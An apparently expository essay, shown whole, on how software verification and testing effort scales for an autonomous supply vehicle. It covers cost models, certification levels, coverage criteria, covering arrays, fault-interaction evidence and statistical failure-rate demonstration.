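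Individual estimates are much less certain than the exponent suggests. Boehm's team found that productivity varied so much across defence projects that estimates based on the raw data were "highly variable". A COCOMO II estimate for an aviation project at the strictest safety level missed the actual effort by 40%.

### Growth over time

Much of the exponential language describes growth over time. AVSI reports that the amount of code in aircraft has doubled about every four years for at least five decades. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the same programme, dates the four-year doubling only from the mid-1990s. In both accounts, the growth is exponential in the strict sense.

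If code size $L$ grows at a rate $g$ per year and effort is proportional to $L^{1.1}$, effort grows at a rate of $1.1g$. Ward's trend line has $g = 0.177$, so code doubles every 3.9 years and effort every 3.6 years. In the 32 years between the first flights of the F-16 and the F-35, the fighters' code doubled every 4.3 years on average and estimated effort every 3.9 years.

AVSI writes that cost rises exponentially with lines of code, and supports this by pointing out that effort is growing at an "alarmingly higher rate". As with Hoffman's projections, growth over the years doesn't establish exponential growth with size. Someone verifying a vehicle this year, with a known number of lines of code, needs to know how effort depends on size. The trend over time is a concern for anyone planning a fleet for twenty years from now, because on Ward's figures the code would be 35 times longer by then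 and the effort 49 times greater.

Cost limits such trends. Ward's trend line would have reached about 45 million lines of code in 2010 and 267 million in 2020. Ward holds the projection at 27 million because the COCOMO II cost estimate for that size is above $10 billion, and the programme assumed that nobody could afford more. Buyers decide how much software to order, so the growth depends partly on the cost of verification.

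### What certified software costs

COCOMO II and the defence data behind similar models leave out much of the verification that matters for an autonomous vehicle. In Boehm's report, the developers' recorded effort ends when they hand the software over for system integration and testing. Field trials of the supply vehicle would come later, so they need a separate estimate.

Several sources estimate verification's share of development. Brat's NASA slide presentation, *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy*, puts verification and validation at 40 to 50% of the cost of aviation software. A chart on the same slide implies a higher share, 71% of the software cost, since it assigns 50% of a typical total cost to software verification and validation and 20% to software development. Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year* estimates that code written in one person-year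 takes 6 to 10 person-years to certify, or 86 to 91% of the total effort. The seven-to-one ratio in Ilachinski's CNA study falls within that range.

These shares differ so much partly because people draw the line between development and verification in different places. Verification effort grows faster than development effort only if its share rises with program length, and none of these figures compares long programs with short ones. If the share is constant, both grow with the same exponent, about 1.1. Some evidence suggests that the share has risen over time. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, cost more than product development for the first time. It attributes this to the hurdles to approval in several countries and the growing integration of cockpit equipment, neither of which is a matter of program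 length.

The consequences of failure affect verification effort much more than the length of the code does. Aviation standards sort software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. (A lower level, E, is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.) A certification cost study once hosted by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives industry experience of output at each level. The study is probably by Rockwell Collins, because the engineering firm Solcept attributes a report with a similar title to that company. The last column converts the output into labour for 100,000 lines, assuming the figures are per engineer and an engineer works 220 days a year.

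| Level | Effect of a failure | Lines per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Catastrophic | 3–12 | 38–152 |
| B | Hazardous | 8–20 | 23–57 |
| C | Major | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | Minor | 25–64 | 7–18 |

A line of code at level A takes five to eight times as much work as one at level D. With an exponent of 1.1, a program would have to be about 10 million times longer for its length alone to raise the work per line fivefold. The same study includes less pessimistic cost models, so the absolute numbers may be too high.

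The spread in productivity within level A, from three to twelve lines a day, also matters more to a budget than the exponent does. Doubling the code from 100,000 to 200,000 lines raises the labour to between 76 and 303 person-years if labour grows linearly with code size, and to between 81 and 325 if the exponent is 1.1. A programme manager would therefore gain far more from finding out the contractor's productivity than from refining the exponent.

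Aviation Today's *DO-178C* quotes a software vendor who puts the cost at about $100 per certified line in some cases. At 3 to 12 lines a day, that is $300 to $1,200 per engineer per day, so the two sources are roughly compatible. Feiler, Wrage and Hansson's estimate of $9.2 billion for 27 million lines works out at $340 per line, even though it assumes 70% of the software is reused.

The cost also depends on when engineers find a fault. AVSI reports that correcting an error late in development can cost 16 to 100 times as much as correcting it during design. It calls this increase exponential too, but development has only a handful of stages, and 100 is the top of the range. Feiler, Wrage and Hansson calculate that mistakes in the requirements account for 79% of the cost of removing defects, and that 62% of the cost arises during integration. These figures are also modelled, using published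 defect rates and an assumption that rework takes up 30% or 50% of the development budget.

### Estimating the tests themselves

Test planners need a model that starts from the tests. Deonandan, Lane and colleagues, in *Cost and Risk Considerations for Test and Evaluation*, describe early work towards one for groups of unmanned and autonomous military systems. They begin with a simple formula for integration testing from the software engineer Ellen George:

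$$\text{effort} = D\,t_D + T\,t_T$$

$D$ is the number of defects the team expects and $t_D$ the average time to find and fix one. $T$ is the number of test cases and $t_T$ the average time to run one. If the supply vehicle's team expects 2,000 defects at 10 hours each and plans 5,000 test cases at 2 hours each, the total is 30,000 hours. If the team instead tested all 16.8 million combinations of the vehicle's 12 factors, the total would be about 33.6 million hours. The formula is linear, so effort grows exponentially only if the number of test cases the team chooses grows exponentially.

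Deonandan and colleagues consider the formula too narrow. Army representatives told them that defects were less of a concern than behaviour that emerges when several systems interact, which nobody can list in advance. The researchers therefore asked people with at least ten years' experience in military testing to rate possible causes of cost from 1 to 5. Among the technical causes, respondents gave high ratings to the number of systems, the complexity of integration, the number of requirements and the maturity of the technology. Among the organisational causes, they rated time pressure highest.

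Only ten people had replied, and their ratings are opinions about what matters, not cost data. The team had not yet fitted a model. It noted that fitting one takes about five finished projects per variable, and that test costs are hard to obtain for systems with so little history. Including all eight technical causes that the paper singles out as important would take about 40 projects. Until someone collects such data, any claim about how the cost of testing autonomous systems grows, exponentially or otherwise, is an extrapolation from other kinds of software.

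### Paths through a program

The number of paths through a program can grow exponentially with the program's length. A path is one complete route through the instructions. For example, the vehicle's route planner might make a series of independent yes-or-no checks, such as whether the bridge is open, whether the road is wet and whether fuel is low, and run different code depending on each result. Every check doubles the number of paths, so $k$ checks give $2^k$ paths. Thirty checks take perhaps a hundred lines of code and give 1,073,741,824 paths. A computer that ran a million tests a second would finish them in about 18 minutes. With 60 checks, it would need about 36,500 years.

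The number of paths depends on how the code is arranged as well as on its length. If the planner stops at the first question with the answer "yes", thirty questions give only 31 paths. If the answer to one question limits the answer to another, some paths can never occur. Loops can greatly increase the number of paths. A few lines that repeat one yes-or-no decision 20 times have over a million paths, and a loop with no limit on its repetitions has infinitely many. Two programs of equal length can therefore have very different numbers of paths, which is another reason a line count is a poor measure of how much there is to check.

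Nobody tests every path in a sizable program, and even if they could, it wouldn't prove the program correct. A path that divides distance by speed to get a travel time may work for every speed except zero, so one successful run doesn't prove the path correct. And if the programmers forgot to check for ice, no path includes that check. Engineers instead use coverage rules that count smaller pieces of the program, such as branches. In a program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row, two runs can take every branch both ways, one with "yes" at each branch and the other with "no".

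Verification effort follows a power law, rather than growing exponentially, only because engineers test a shrinking fraction of the paths. How much the untested paths matter depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a typical fault. A fault in one branch of the route planner lies on half of all its paths, so ten randomly chosen paths would miss it only about once in a thousand attempts, however many questions the planner contains. But a fault that appears only when all 30 answers take particular values lies on one path in a billion, so ten random paths would almost certainly miss it.

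### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Cost models adjust the line count to reflect the work of producing the software. Boehm's report does this with "equivalent" lines. Unmodified purchased components count as zero. For older code that a team adapts, one commercial model weights redesign at 40%, rewriting at 25% and retesting at 35%, so a 100,000-line module that needs only a full retest counts as 35,000 lines. This is sensible for estimating labour, but it is a poor guide to how the vehicle might fail, because a purchased map program that counts as zero lines can still direct the vehicle into a river.

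Lines of code are an even less reliable measure for learned components. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of how the Pentagon buys and assures software, points out that a neural network's behaviour depends on parameters, often called weights, whose values come from training. There can be billions of weights, and retraining can change all of them without changing the code, so an auditor can't judge whether the network is safe by reading the code. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and engineers can use almost the same few hundred lines for a network with a million weights as for one with a billion. COCOMO II would therefore give nearly the same estimate for both.

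Learned components also have branches that aren't included in a count of lines of code. A common type of artificial neuron passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one, which amounts to a yes-or-no decision. A network with 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ patterns of decisions, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, though many may be impossible. The National Academies add that a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. A tester therefore can't assume that the vehicle will treat two nearly identical camera images alike.

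Counting each weight as a line would be no better, because nobody writes or reviews weights one at a time. At 12 lines a day, a billion weights would take an absurd total of nearly 380,000 person-years. For a learned component, the useful measures are the range of inputs it has to handle and the evidence of how it performs across that range.

### Code written by AI

AI coding tools also weaken the link between lines of code and effort. COCOMO II is based on projects in which people wrote the code, so more lines meant more work. A tool that writes the same function in twice as many lines would multiply the model's estimate by 2.14 without adding any behaviour to verify. Existing counting rules don't resolve this. For automatically generated code, Boehm's report counts the instructions that engineers gave the generator during development, but counts the generated lines during maintenance. If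 the same rule applies to AI, a one-paragraph request that produces 5,000 lines counts as almost nothing during development and as 5,000 lines during maintenance.

The National Academies summarise evidence on the use and effects of AI coding tools. In three field experiments, developers with the assistant GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks on average. In a large annual survey, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024. A partner at the investment firm Y Combinator said in March 2025 that a quarter of its current start-ups had codebases that were 95% AI-generated, although it is unclear what that percentage measures. The field experiments counted tasks rather than lines of code, and a task can add lines, remove them or leave the total unchanged. If 26% more tasks did mean 26% more code, an exponent of 1.1 would imply about 29% more effort to develop and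 check it.

Evidence on defects is more directly relevant to review. Pearce and colleagues found known types of security weakness in about 40% of the code that Copilot produced in their tests. Fu and colleagues found them in 24 to 29% of the AI-generated code that developers had added to open-source projects. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. The National Academies conclude that developers have to review what the tools produce. If a quarter of the generated pieces contain a weakness, reviewers still have to read all of them to find it, so the work grows with the volume of code. The tools in these studies are several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. None of the three studies measured how long review takes.

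The overall savings from AI depend on verification's share of the effort. If writing the code takes one person-year and certifying it takes seven, a tool that halves the writing time saves only 6% of the total. If writing and verification take equal effort, it saves 25%. Larger savings in certified software require using AI for verification as well, and the National Academies note that the tools can already write tests and look for defects.

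Using AI to write both the code and the tests is risky because requirements in ordinary language are often ambiguous. For example, the supply vehicle has to stop within 20 metres of spotting an obstacle. A model could misinterpret this as stopping within 20 metres of the obstacle itself, then write code and tests based on the same misreading, and the code would pass.

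## Choosing a manageable set of tests

Whether people or AI tools write the tests, a team can run only a tiny share of the supply vehicle's 16.8 million combinations, so it needs a rule for choosing which to run. The table compares rules for $n$ factors with $v$ settings each, assuming each simulated drive takes a minute.

| What the tests include | Tests needed | Growth with number of factors | Tests for the vehicle | Time on one computer |
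|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Every setting at least once | $v$ | None | 4 | 4 minutes |
| One normal drive, then each other setting alone | $1 + n(v-1)$ | Linear | 37 | 37 minutes |
| Every pair of settings | At least $v^2$ | Roughly logarithmic | 24 | 24 minutes |
| Every triple of settings | At least $v^3$ | Roughly logarithmic | 121 | 2 hours |
| Every combination of four settings | At least $v^4$ | Roughly logarithmic | 508 | 8 hours |
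| Every full combination | $v^n$ | Exponential | 16,777,216 | 32 years |

Covering every pair takes fewer tests than changing one factor at a time, because each test can cover many new pairs. Only the last rule requires a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of factors. The others stay manageable because they leave most combinations untested, so their value depends on which combinations cause failures.

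### Coverage inside the code

Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests has exercised. Suppose the vehicle's software contains the rule "stop if there is an obstacle or the road is flooded". Programmers call the whole rule a decision and call the obstacle and the flood its conditions.

The required coverage rises with the software's safety level, of which A is the strictest. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the rules in DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aviation software standard. For levels A to C, the tests have to run every statement, which a single drive towards an obstacle would do here. For levels A and B, the tests also have to make every decision come out both true and false, which adds a drive on a clear road. Both drives would succeed even if the programmer had forgotten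 about floods.

Level A software also needs modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough for the stopping rule: an obstacle alone, a flood alone, and neither. The flood test would expose the programmer's mistake.

A decision with $n$ conditions generally needs at least $n+1$ tests, one as a baseline and one for each condition, while testing every combination takes $2^n$. With 10 conditions, the minimum is generally 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. An exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues involves a decision with 36 inputs, which raises the minimum to 37 and the full set to 68.7 billion. Running the full set at 100 tests a second would take 22 years.

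Decisions that large are rare. The tutorial reports 20,256 decisions in the software of five aircraft units. About 81% had a single condition and 98.5% had five or fewer, so each of those would need at most 32 tests to cover every combination. Only 77 decisions had more than ten conditions, so exponential growth made exhaustive testing impractical for well under 1% of the decisions in this software.

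Running fewer tests can miss an error even in the smallest case. If the programmer wrote "stop if exactly one of these is true", the vehicle would pass all three tests but drive on when it met an obstacle on a flooded road, which is the fourth, untested combination.

Engineers are supposed to write the tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Code that no test has run then points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function nobody asked for. Meeting the rule is still expensive, even with linear growth. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimates that it typically takes 85 to 90% or more of a software development budget.

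Structural coverage is far less informative about a neural network, because one image may exercise nearly all of the code, whatever the network's weights are. Some researchers instead measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated. NIST doubts that neuron coverage has much to do with safety. In principle, two images could switch each of 300 neurons on once and off once, while leaving almost all of the $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns untested.

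### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing applies a similar economy to the situations outside the vehicle. The team lists the factors and their settings, decides how many factors at a time it wants to cover, and has software produce a set of tests that includes every such combination at least once. Mathematicians call the result a covering array. This one covers all pairs of three two-setting factors in four tests instead of eight:

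| Test | Light | Road | Traffic |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Busy |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Busy |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Clear |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. No test combines night, a wet road and busy traffic, so these tests would not find a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

NIST gives the number of combinations to cover, for $t$ factors at a time, as

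$$v^t \times \frac{n!}{t!\,(n-t)!}$$

The vehicle's 12 factors form 66 pairs, each with 16 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,056. They also form 220 triples, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 14,080. One drive fixes all 12 factors, so it covers one combination for each pair and each triple. Covering every combination therefore takes at least 16 drives for pairs and 64 for triples, and exactly that many if no combination is repeated. Colbourn, a mathematician who for many years kept the standard tables of covering arrays, gives the general minimum as $v^t$, where $v$ is the number of settings per factor and $t$ is the number of factors in each combination.

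With four settings per factor, 16 tests can cover all pairs of up to five factors. With more factors, some pairs must be tested more than once. Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues (2019) give proven minimums of 19 tests for six factors and 21 for seven in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*. For the vehicle's 12 factors, *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2019) lists an array of 24 tests that its authors found by computer search. It also lists one of 25 tests for 13 factors. Colbourn (2013) gives an array of 26 tests for 15 factors. The figures for triples in the next table also come from published arrays, and smaller ones may exist.

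| Factors, 4 settings each | Tests for all pairs | Tests for all triples | All combinations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 21 | 88 | 16,384 |
| 12 | 24 | 121 | 16.8 million |
| 15 | 26 | 124 | 1.07 billion |

The three extra factors that multiplied the full count by 64 add two tests for pairs and three for triples.

Random tests illustrate why the growth is so slow. A random drive includes any particular pair of settings with probability 1/16, so $N$ drives miss it with probability $(15/16)^N$. With 12 factors, the expected number of missed pairs is $1{,}056 \times (15/16)^N$, which falls below one at 108 drives. Doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but about 21 more drives offset this, regardless of the starting number of factors. Because each doubling adds the same number of drives, the total grows logarithmically. Well-designed arrays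 also grow logarithmically, but from a much lower starting number.

For large numbers of factors, the number of tests in published arrays grows somewhat faster than this, probably because nobody has found the smallest possible arrays. Covering all triples takes 124 tests for 16 factors, 244 for 64, 409 for 256 and 602 for 1,024, so each fourfold increase in factors adds a little more than the one before. Still, going from 10 factors to 10,000 raises the number of tests only from 112 to 998.

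Teams may end up with more tests than the smallest published array contains. For 10 factors with four settings each, NIST's guide for testers, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, reports that 151 tests cover every combination of settings for any three factors. Published arrays do this with 112 tests, while purely random selection needs more than 900. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that Colbourn's standard tables of these arrays disappeared in 2025, when Colbourn had retired and Arizona State University redesigned its website. The Internet Archive and Grömping's online repository still have copies.

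The number of tests depends much more on the number of settings per factor, $v$, and on $t$. When $t$ is fixed, the minimum, $v^t$, grows as a power of $v$, not "exponentially with the number of values" as NIST writes. Doubling the vehicle's settings from four to eight raises the minimum for triples from 64 to 512. The minimum does grow exponentially with $t$, because with four settings each additional factor in the combinations multiplies it by four. Covering every combination of six factors then takes at least 4,096 tests, and perhaps two or three times as many in practice. One computer could run those in three to nine days, but field trials on that scale would be infeasible for most programmes.

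### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

If no fault needs more than three particular settings to trigger it, 121 tests can find every fault that 16.8 million would. Nobody can know this in advance for a new system, so Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, researchers at NIST and NASA, looked at past failures. Their 2004 paper, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier collections.

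In the NASA system, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, at most two conditions triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures in an early Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, and no failure needed more than six. Some of those failure reports were unclear about which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful conditions, so the true maximum may be lower than six.

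NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* adds network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module in which researchers had planted the errors. The maximum number of factors that interacted to cause a failure was between four and six in each collection. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught.

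The evidence is incomplete, since only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Failure reports also record only failures that somebody has experienced, and faults that require many conditions rarely appear. If all settings are equally likely, a fault that requires two particular settings appears on one drive in 16, while a fault that requires eight appears on one in 65,536. A tester could easily miss the second, but a fleet making 1,000 drives a day would encounter it about every two months.

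One of the earlier studies tested the Remote Agent, a program similar to the supply vehicle's route planner. It was an experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe that planned spacecraft operations without human intervention. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that made its plans incorrect or kept it from finding a plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The testers did not investigate how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs. Testing pairs is therefore a starting point for a planner, and the study doesn't show that testing triples would be enough.

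### Learned perception and sequences of decisions

None of these collections consists of failures in learned components, and there is reason to doubt that the pattern applies to them. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn reproduce the pattern with a model based on how many conditions programmers put in each branch of their code. Most decisions in the aircraft software that Hayhurst and colleagues describe had one condition, so it makes sense that most faults would need only a few conditions to trigger them. A neural network has no programmer-written branches, and its response to an image can depend on thousands of pixels together.

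The pattern might still hold for factors that people can name, such as light and rain. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. If each factor had four settings, one random drive in 256 would include that combination, and a test array that covers every combination of four factors would be certain to include it. But the array would cover it only if somebody had listed the height of other vehicles as a factor.

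Experiments with driving software are encouraging but limited. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), whose results NIST quotes, compared combinatorial, search-based and random testing of automated driving functions in simulation. Combinatorial tests that covered all triples found every type of fault on their list, but the other two methods did not do so in every experiment. Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced faults into a driver-assistance system and found that choosing scenarios by their interactions took much less effort and caught no fewer faults. Both studies measured success against known faults, so neither can rule out failures that occur only when five or six factors combine.

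Learned components may also fail only some of the time under the same listed conditions, a difficulty that covering arrays were not designed for. If dusk and wet leaves together make the vehicle miss a pedestrian on 30% of drives, one drive with that pair will probably not reveal the problem, but nine independent drives have a 96% chance of revealing it. Repeating the 24-test array nine times takes 216 drives, which is still practical in simulation.

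Sequences of decisions are harder to cover. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may work less well for real-time software and other programs in which the order of events matters. A tester could treat the exits at ten junctions as ten factors, and 24 drives would cover every pair of exits at any two junctions. But the vehicle chooses its own exits, so the tester can only block roads and hope that it takes the intended route. A fault may also depend on a particular order of five or six choices, and the 24 drives would include only 24 of the million possible histories.

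Outdoors, testers often can't choose conditions such as fog, but they can record the conditions of each drive and calculate which combinations have occurred. *Challenges of Assured Autonomy* (Kuhn, 2024) includes this measurement of input coverage among recent approaches to assuring autonomous systems. NIST reports that a set of spacecraft tests that engineers had designed by conventional methods covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 67% of combinations of four. A similar calculation for the supply vehicle's drives would show which situations to simulate, though a high percentage would mean only that the vehicle had encountered most of the combinations, not that it had handled them well.

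### Measuring effects and searching for failures

Covering arrays are designed to trigger failures. To measure how much each factor matters, testers use designed experiments. Suppose the vehicle stops in 14, 19, 16 and 21 metres in the four tests in the small array above. The average is 20 metres on a wet road and 15 on a dry one, so rain adds about 5 metres. Comparing the same four drives in this way shows that darkness changes the average by 2 metres and traffic doesn't change it. Changing one factor at a time would also take four drives, but each estimate would use only two of them instead of all four.

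The zero effect for traffic might be misleading. Traffic was busy only in the two tests that had either rain or darkness but not both. If rain and darkness together lengthen the stopping distance by more than the sum of their separate effects, the extra distance can cancel out a real effect of traffic. Running all eight combinations would separate the traffic effect from the combined effect of rain and darkness.

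Resolving such ambiguities takes many more tests than covering the same pairs. For the vehicle's 12 factors, a model with separate effects has 37 unknown quantities, and including every interaction between two factors raises that to

$$1 + n(v-1) + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}(v-1)^2 = 631$$

The team needs at least 631 drives to measure all these interactions, one for each unknown, but only 24 to encounter every pair of settings once. The number of unknowns grows roughly as the square of the number of factors, so doubling the factors to 24 raises it to 2,557.

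Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next test. Brat, in *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, describes a NASA tool called Margins that works this way. It starts with a broad set of tests, which can be a covering array, and sorts the outcomes into safe and unsafe. It then estimates the boundary between the two, calculates how uncertain the estimate is, and picks new tests near the dangerous inputs it has already found. The cycle repeats until the uncertainty is small enough.

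This can save many tests when few factors matter. Suppose the vehicle refuses to enter gaps narrower than some threshold between two and four metres. A team that always tests the middle of the remaining range can locate the threshold to within 2 millimetres in ten drives, whereas testing at every 2-millimetre step would take about a thousand. With two factors the boundary is a line, and with three it is a surface. If the team divides each factor into ten slices, an irregular boundary passes through roughly 10 cells with two factors, 100 with three and 100 billion with twelve. The number of tests therefore still grows exponentially with the number of factors, unless the boundary has a simple shape or most of the factors turn out to be irrelevant.

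Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an industrial vision-based control system for cars with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most dangerous scenarios it has found. According to results that NIST quotes, guiding the search with machine learning found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the evolutionary search alone. This comparison doesn't show how many dangerous scenarios both searches missed.

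A search that concentrates on tests near known failures can easily miss a different kind of failure elsewhere, which may be why search-based testing missed some fault types in the 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues. Starting from a covering array, as Margins can, reduces that risk. The share of tests that fail also does not indicate how often the vehicle would fail in service, because the search deliberately targets failures.

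### Judging the results

Testers have to judge whether the system passed each test, so a larger set of tests means more results to judge. Software engineers call a source of correct answers a test oracle, and NIST's guide for testers describes several. The easiest method is to look only for crashes and other obvious failures. Programmers can also build checks into the code, and in tests of smart cards such checks found 80 to 90% of errors. A third method is to calculate the expected result from a mathematical model of the system.

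These methods work for the supply vehicle's braking, since a simulator can measure whether it stopped within 20 metres. They work less well for its choice of route. Suppose it reaches a swollen ford, and the only alternative is a detour that would deliver the supplies four hours late. Two experienced drivers may disagree about what it should do, and a model that gives a single right answer would match only one driver's judgement. The Department of Defense guidebook's list of the main difficulties for test teams includes subjective, inconsistent or untestable requirements for autonomous behaviour.

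The team can settle some disputes before testing. "Cross only when safe" becomes checkable if the army decides that the vehicle must never enter water deeper than 50 centimetres. Where no such limit is possible, the team can agree on a range of acceptable actions and fail the vehicle only if it acts outside that range. With both approaches, people argue about the requirements instead of the test results, and those who will use the vehicle can take part.

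Testers can also find faults without knowing the right answer, which NIST's *Our Research Program* lists as a separate research area. For example, they can run two drives that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a parked truck. If the vehicle crosses the ford in one drive and takes the detour in the other, it made at least one of those decisions for a bad reason. This comparison won't catch a bad decision that the vehicle makes both times.

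Everything else needs human judgement, which makes a large test set slow to review. If an expert takes ten minutes to review a drive, the 121 drives that cover all triples take 20 hours. Covering all combinations of six requires at least 4,096 drives, which take 683 hours to review, or about 17 working weeks, although one computer could simulate them in three days. The labour is proportional to the number of tests, so it grows slowly when the team adds factors and quickly when it asks for larger combinations.

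Having several experts review each drive multiplies the labour, but it also shows how much they disagree. If they are split over 5% of the drives, the vehicle's measured failure rate can change by five percentage points depending on whose judgement is used. The team would do better to report those drives separately than to settle them by majority vote, because a 2% failure rate means little when the experts disagree about 5% of the results.

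### Signs of a poor factor list

All these methods depend on the list of factors and settings, and the tests can give some warning that it is inadequate. One sign is code that never runs. NIST explains this with a simple condition. Let $M$ be the share of combinations that the tests cover, and $B$ the smallest share that triggers any branch of the program. The tests are certain to reach every branch if

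$$M + B > 1$$

If a branch runs only when it is both dark and wet, and each of those factors has two settings, one combination in four triggers it. Tests that cover more than 75% of the combinations must include that one. A covering array has $M = 1$, so it should reach every branch that the listed settings can trigger. If branch coverage is well below 100%, NIST advises changing the settings or covering larger combinations. For instance, code for icy roads that never runs suggests that no temperature setting is below freezing, but the code could also be unreachable, so somebody has to read it.

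This warning is weakest for neural networks, where the team needs it most, because nearly any image exercises all of a network's code. Unexplained variation between drives with the same listed settings may come from a bad merger, a missing factor, or random behavior in the vehicle itself. Repeating a drive in a simulator with everything held fixed, including the random numbers, can help the team distinguish a missing factor from random behavior.

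An array for the vehicle might include an impossible test, such as a drive on ice at the hottest temperature setting. Deleting that drive also deletes the 65 other pairs of settings it covers, some of which may appear nowhere else. The team should instead tell the software which combinations can't occur and have it build a new array. If a large share of the drives are impossible, the factors probably overlap, and the team may be able to replace two of them with one.

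The clearest sign of a missing factor is a failure in a field trial that the team can't describe using the factors on its list. If the vehicle stops in front of a puddle that reflects the sky, and the list includes rain and light but not reflections, testing larger combinations of the existing factors won't help. If the team adds reflections as a thirteenth factor with four settings, the smallest published array covering all pairs of settings grows from 24 tests to 25.

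## Demonstrating a failure rate by operation and simulation

A team that can't list every factor can still estimate how often the vehicle fails by sending it on missions like those it will carry out in service and counting the failures. The missions have to be a random sample from the operational profile, which is the set of probabilities of different situations in real use. If 8% of supply runs will take place at night in the rain, about 8% of the test missions should too. On real roads, the vehicle will encounter puddles that reflect the sky about as often in such a sample as in service, even if nobody has thought of reflections.

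### Why the number of states drops out

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen mission ends in failure. One mission succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent missions all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, the team needs a run of successes so long that a vehicle exactly at the limit would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

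$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 missions therefore takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the number of missions required is the same for 16.8 million combinations as for 17.6 trillion. Opinion polls work the same way, since 1,000 randomly chosen people represent a country of 300 million about as well as a country of 5 million.

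| Failure limit | Failure-free missions needed | Field trials, 100 vehicles, one mission a day each | Simulation, one computer, one minute per mission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 82 years | 6 years |

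The number of missions needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number less, from $3/p$ to $4.6/p$. If the vehicle fails once during the trial, the team can still support the same claim at 95% confidence with $4.7/p$ missions in total, provided it planned for this in advance. Extending the trial after each failure until the results meet the limit would weaken the claim.

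A vehicle needs a failure rate well below the limit to be likely to pass the trial. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 missions, a vehicle that averages one in 20,000 has half the allowed rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 missions without failing. One that averages a failure in 100,000 missions has a 74% chance. An army that sets the limit at the worst rate it could tolerate should therefore expect to reject some acceptable vehicles, or pay for a longer trial that allows a few failures.

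### When the state count comes back

The army may want to know that no combination is fatal, which is a much stronger requirement than a low failure rate. If exactly one of $N$ equally likely combinations sends the vehicle into a river, then $p = 1/N$, and the team needs about $3N$ missions. With 12 factors, that is 50 million simulated drives, which take one computer 96 years. Running every combination once would take only 32 years, because it avoids the repeats in random sampling. Three more factors multiply both figures by 64. Random testing therefore avoids exponential growth only if the tolerated failure rate doesn't shrink as the number of combinations grows.

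A trial of 30,000 missions has about a 0.2% chance of including the fatal combination. The risk may be acceptable in ordinary service, since 100 vehicles each running one mission a day would encounter the combination about once in 460 years.

### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually state the limit as a failure rate per hour. If the rate $\lambda$ is constant, the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ takes about $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours. The best-known limit, for civil airliners, is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for a single unit.

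Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which could fail.

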